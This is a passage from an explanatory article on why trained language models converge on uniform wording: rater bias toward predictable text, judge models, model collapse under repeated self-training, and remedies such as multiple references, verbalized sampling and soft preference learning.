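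When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the effective rank of the embeddings (roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary) rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. With the strongest of the reworded prompts, the share of answers that the labelling model could not assign to an idea rose from 20% to at least 39%. A developer who looked only at embeddings could mistake new vocabulary, or less intelligible answers, for new ideas.

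### Why familiar text wins

Part of the sameness may come from the people who rate models' answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar text and that training on their ratings passes the preference on. They model the reward for an answer y to a question x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p₀(y|x),

plus noise. Here r_true is the answer's real quality and p₀ is its probability under a base model, one that has not yet learned to follow instructions or please raters. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

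The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful, with α at 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did. This is good evidence that correctness alone doesn't explain the preference for predictable answers. But the answers in a pair could differ in clarity or completeness, so some of the preference may be justified.

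*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what happens when a model trains on such rewards, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The optimal distribution is

p(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose three equally good wordings start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is twice β, so γ is 3. After training, their probabilities are 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004, so the rarest wording has almost disappeared despite being as good as the others.

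Models that judge answers might learn the same preference, which would affect every method that uses a judge or reward model. Nik Khah and Bahreini (*Is the Judge Its Twin?*, 2026) tested this by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training. At each stage, the model wrote 200 short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Training made one family's stories 7–9% less surprising per token and the other's 24–25% less, with each family's stories measured by the opposite family's base model.

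When the models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. For the pairs that differed most, the 95% upper bound on that increase was about 5 points. Larger judges, or judges of factual answers, might behave differently.

Asking a judge to reward creativity could lead it to reward incoherent text. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked one trained judge which text was more creative, it picked a word-scrambled copy of a story over the original 87% of the time.

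Judges and reward models may also score one good wording above another for no good reason. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings per answer and found that the models' scores matched the ratings less well among answers of similar quality. Some of this drop is expected, because such answers differ less in the ratings being predicted. But an aggregator that always takes the top-scoring answer will still choose one of them, and may choose the same style every time.

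It is unclear which stage of training removes the most variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After this training, 40–79% of TruthfulQA questions drew answers with only one meaning. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, however, stories became more predictable to an outside model, and almost all of that change happened during supervised fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage differs between model families, and that some models' output is more varied than the text they are meant to imitate. Avoiding DPO therefore does not reliably protect unusual phrasings.

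### Repeated training on model-written text

Rare wordings can also disappear by chance. If a teacher uses a wording 1% of the time, a set of 100 answers has a 37% chance of omitting it. A student trained on that set gets no example of the wording, and if the student then generates the next model's training data, the wording becomes less likely to return.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, describe the general limit. If a model trains only on its own output, then

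I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t),

where Z_t is the model after round t, X is the task it should learn, and I is the information that one carries about the other. Each round can preserve what the model knows about the task or lose some of it, but can't add to it. The limit no longer applies when something outside the loop contributes information, such as a program that checks answers or a fixed teacher. So it doesn't predict that a student will deteriorate after training once on answers from several outside teachers. It is more relevant to a model that trains on its own majority answers, or to a series of students that each teach the next.

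A common safeguard against model collapse is to keep all the earlier data, including the original human text, and add each new round to it. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, show that this can fail when the new samples are selected. In their model, the data follow a normal distribution, and each round adds only the new samples closest to a fixed target. Even though all earlier data are kept, the variance shrinks towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly, at a rate of about t^(−ψ) after t rounds, where ψ is a positive constant.

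Selecting the most typical answers can quickly reduce variety. If answers vary along one scale in a bell curve and a developer keeps the half closest to the average, the variance falls to 14% of its original value. If the next model's answers form a bell curve with this smaller variance and the developer selects again, it falls to 2%. Keeping the old data would slow the decline.

MBR also favours answers near the centre, but it finds the centre from the pool instead of using a fixed target. Language is far more complicated than a normal distribution, so the proof only suggests what repeated MBR training might do to rare wordings.

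### A pipeline that rewrites every answer

Some training pipelines standardise wording deliberately. In Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, a model writes new questions, many aimed at skills it is weak in. GPT-5 mini then checks a candidate answer to each question. If the answer is correct, GPT-5 mini is prompted to rewrite it into a "clean canonical reference answer". If not, it supplies a correct one. Each round adds 500 questions, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on all the human and synthetic data so far.

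After five rounds, the average accuracy of five small models on four reasoning tests was 1.8 to 2.1 points higher than before training and 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than with human data alone. Accuracy can therefore improve even when answers are standardised.

Luo and colleagues measured variety on encyclopedia text using perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a model to predict. Text that Llama 3 8B generated in the ordinary way was concentrated at low perplexity, even at a high sampling temperature. Their method produced a wider spread, closer to that of human text. When they trained successive models on the ordinary high-temperature text, perplexity on held-out human text rose from the first model to the fifth, but it stayed stable with their method.

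The wider spread comes from the way the model writes, not from the rewriting. At each position, the method multiplies a token's probability by its rank to the power of a constant, which is 0.75 when the model writes questions. This raises the probability of the tenth most likely token by a factor of 5.6 relative to the first. Removing this step lowered Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on the reasoning tests only from 45.2% to 44.9%.

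Every synthetic-data method in the comparison used the same rewriting, and Luo and colleagues did not train a student on the answers in their original wording. The effect of canonical answers on a student's phrasing is therefore unknown.

### Several wordings for each question

The most direct remedy is to train on several correct wordings. Ben-David and colleagues created extra references by replacing connectives such as "as a result" with alternatives from a list, such as "hence" or "therefore". They trained on each version as a separate example, without increasing the number of training steps. The table shows the percentage of outputs on Wikipedia text that matched a reference exactly.

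| Training data | Matched any valid version | Matched the original reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reference | 67.9 | 63.9 |
| All versions | 69.9 | 53.0 |

The extra references appeared to do serious damage under the ordinary test, mostly because that test counted valid connectives as wrong. The benefit varied by type of connective. On sports text, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 74.5% for contrasts such as "however" but fell slightly, from 47.0% to 46.4%, for additions such as "moreover".

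Such lists work for connectives, but a longer answer usually needs a person or a model to paraphrase it and check that the meaning has not changed. More targets also don't guarantee more variety. In the MBR-n experiments on translation, the students' translations became less varied as the number of central targets rose.

### Choosing the content first, then the wording

A pool often contains several wordings already. A developer could group its answers by meaning, choose a group, and draw one answer from that group at random as the target. In Pool 1, each of the three Canberra wordings would have a one-in-three chance. Over many questions, the student would train on both plain and unusual phrasings, but not on the answers the aggregator rejected. None of the studies discussed here trained a student this way on several teachers' answers.

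The draw would sometimes select a poor wording. "Parliament sits in Canberra" is a less direct reply than "The capital is Canberra", and a student that often imitated indirect replies would be less helpful. A minimum quality score could remove the worst wordings, but if the scoring model gives familiar text higher scores, the minimum might also remove good unusual wordings.

A program should make the draw, because language models are bad at choosing at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that had to choose evenly among options picked the same option in more than 94% of calls.

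If the pool contains only one wording, a model can write others. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers and their probabilities in one prompt, instead of repeating the same request. In creative writing, this raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and improved human ratings by 25.7%. Tests showed no loss of factual accuracy or safety, although quality fell when the model had to write too many answers at once. The gain might be smaller for wordings of a single fact, which can vary less than jokes and stories.

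Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, reverse the order by generating varied content first and correcting it afterwards. A base model wrote 1,000 school mathematics problems with solutions, and GPT-4o corrected them. A small Llama student trained on the corrected problems solved 35.8% of the test problems, compared with 22.4% when GPT-4o wrote all the training problems itself. The student did no better when trained on the base model's uncorrected problems, solving about 22%, so it needed both variety and correction. But much of the variety was in the problems, so the experiment doesn't show that rewording one answer would help as much.

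### Soft targets and rewards for variety

A soft target can preserve an unusual first word such as "Parliament" without anyone listing the alternatives, but it also preserves wrong answers such as "Sydney" unless the developer removes them first. FuseLLM slightly improved accuracy on benchmarks that did not measure how varied the student's phrasing was.

Reinforcement learning can leave the wording open, as Compute as Teacher does by scoring answers on content criteria. Li, Sun and Deng point out more generally that a coarse signal, such as whether an answer is correct, treats all acceptable outputs as equivalent, whereas a single reference text does not. But equal rewards don't create variety, and the answers in Compute as Teacher still became more alike during training.

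To encourage variety directly, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* changes the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. The usual penalty is

Σ p log p − Σ p log p₀, summed over the possible answers.

The first sum is high when the model concentrates on a few answers, and the second part is high when it gives answers that its starting version found unlikely. The proposed method, Soft Preference Learning, weights the two parts separately. With weights a and b, the optimal distribution becomes

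p(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x)^(b/a) × exp(r(x, y)/a).

The method produced more varied wording and content, and higher accuracy on hard tasks where the model could make repeated attempts.

If raters' preference for familiar text adds α log p₀ to the reward, the exponent becomes (b + α)/a. With a and b at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the exponent is 3, as in the earlier example. Raising a to 0.3 lowers it to 1, so familiar wordings no longer take probability from equally good but less familiar ones.

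But raising *a* also weakens the effect of the reward for being right. Suppose a correct and a wrong answer start out equally likely, and the correct one's true reward is 0.3 higher. Training makes the correct answer 20 times as likely as the wrong one when *a* is 0.1, but only 2.7 times as likely when *a* is 0.3. The extra variety helps when a later step can pick out the correct answer, but is riskier when a user receives a single answer.

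### When uniform wording does no harm

Someone who asks for a translation or the capital of Australia usually needs one good answer, and loses little if the model gives everyone the same wording. Most of Ben-David and colleagues' raters found the alternative connectives equally good, so readers would hardly have missed them. Uniform answers are also easier for a program to check, and may suit a small student model with limited capacity.

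Consistent wording can be safer in medical advice. "Take one tablet every twelve hours" and "Take two tablets a day" look like paraphrases, but a patient could follow the second by taking both tablets at once. A developer might reasonably prefer one carefully checked instruction to several natural-sounding versions.

Making text less predictable can also make it worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier research in which higher sampling temperatures increased incoherence more than novelty. When they themselves tried to make one model's stories less predictable, some no longer made sense.

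The case for preserving unusual phrasings is stronger when the student will be used for fiction or brainstorming, where people want alternatives, or to write training data for later models. A student that grades answers also has to recognise that "Parliament sits in Canberra" gives the right city, even if it would never write that sentence.
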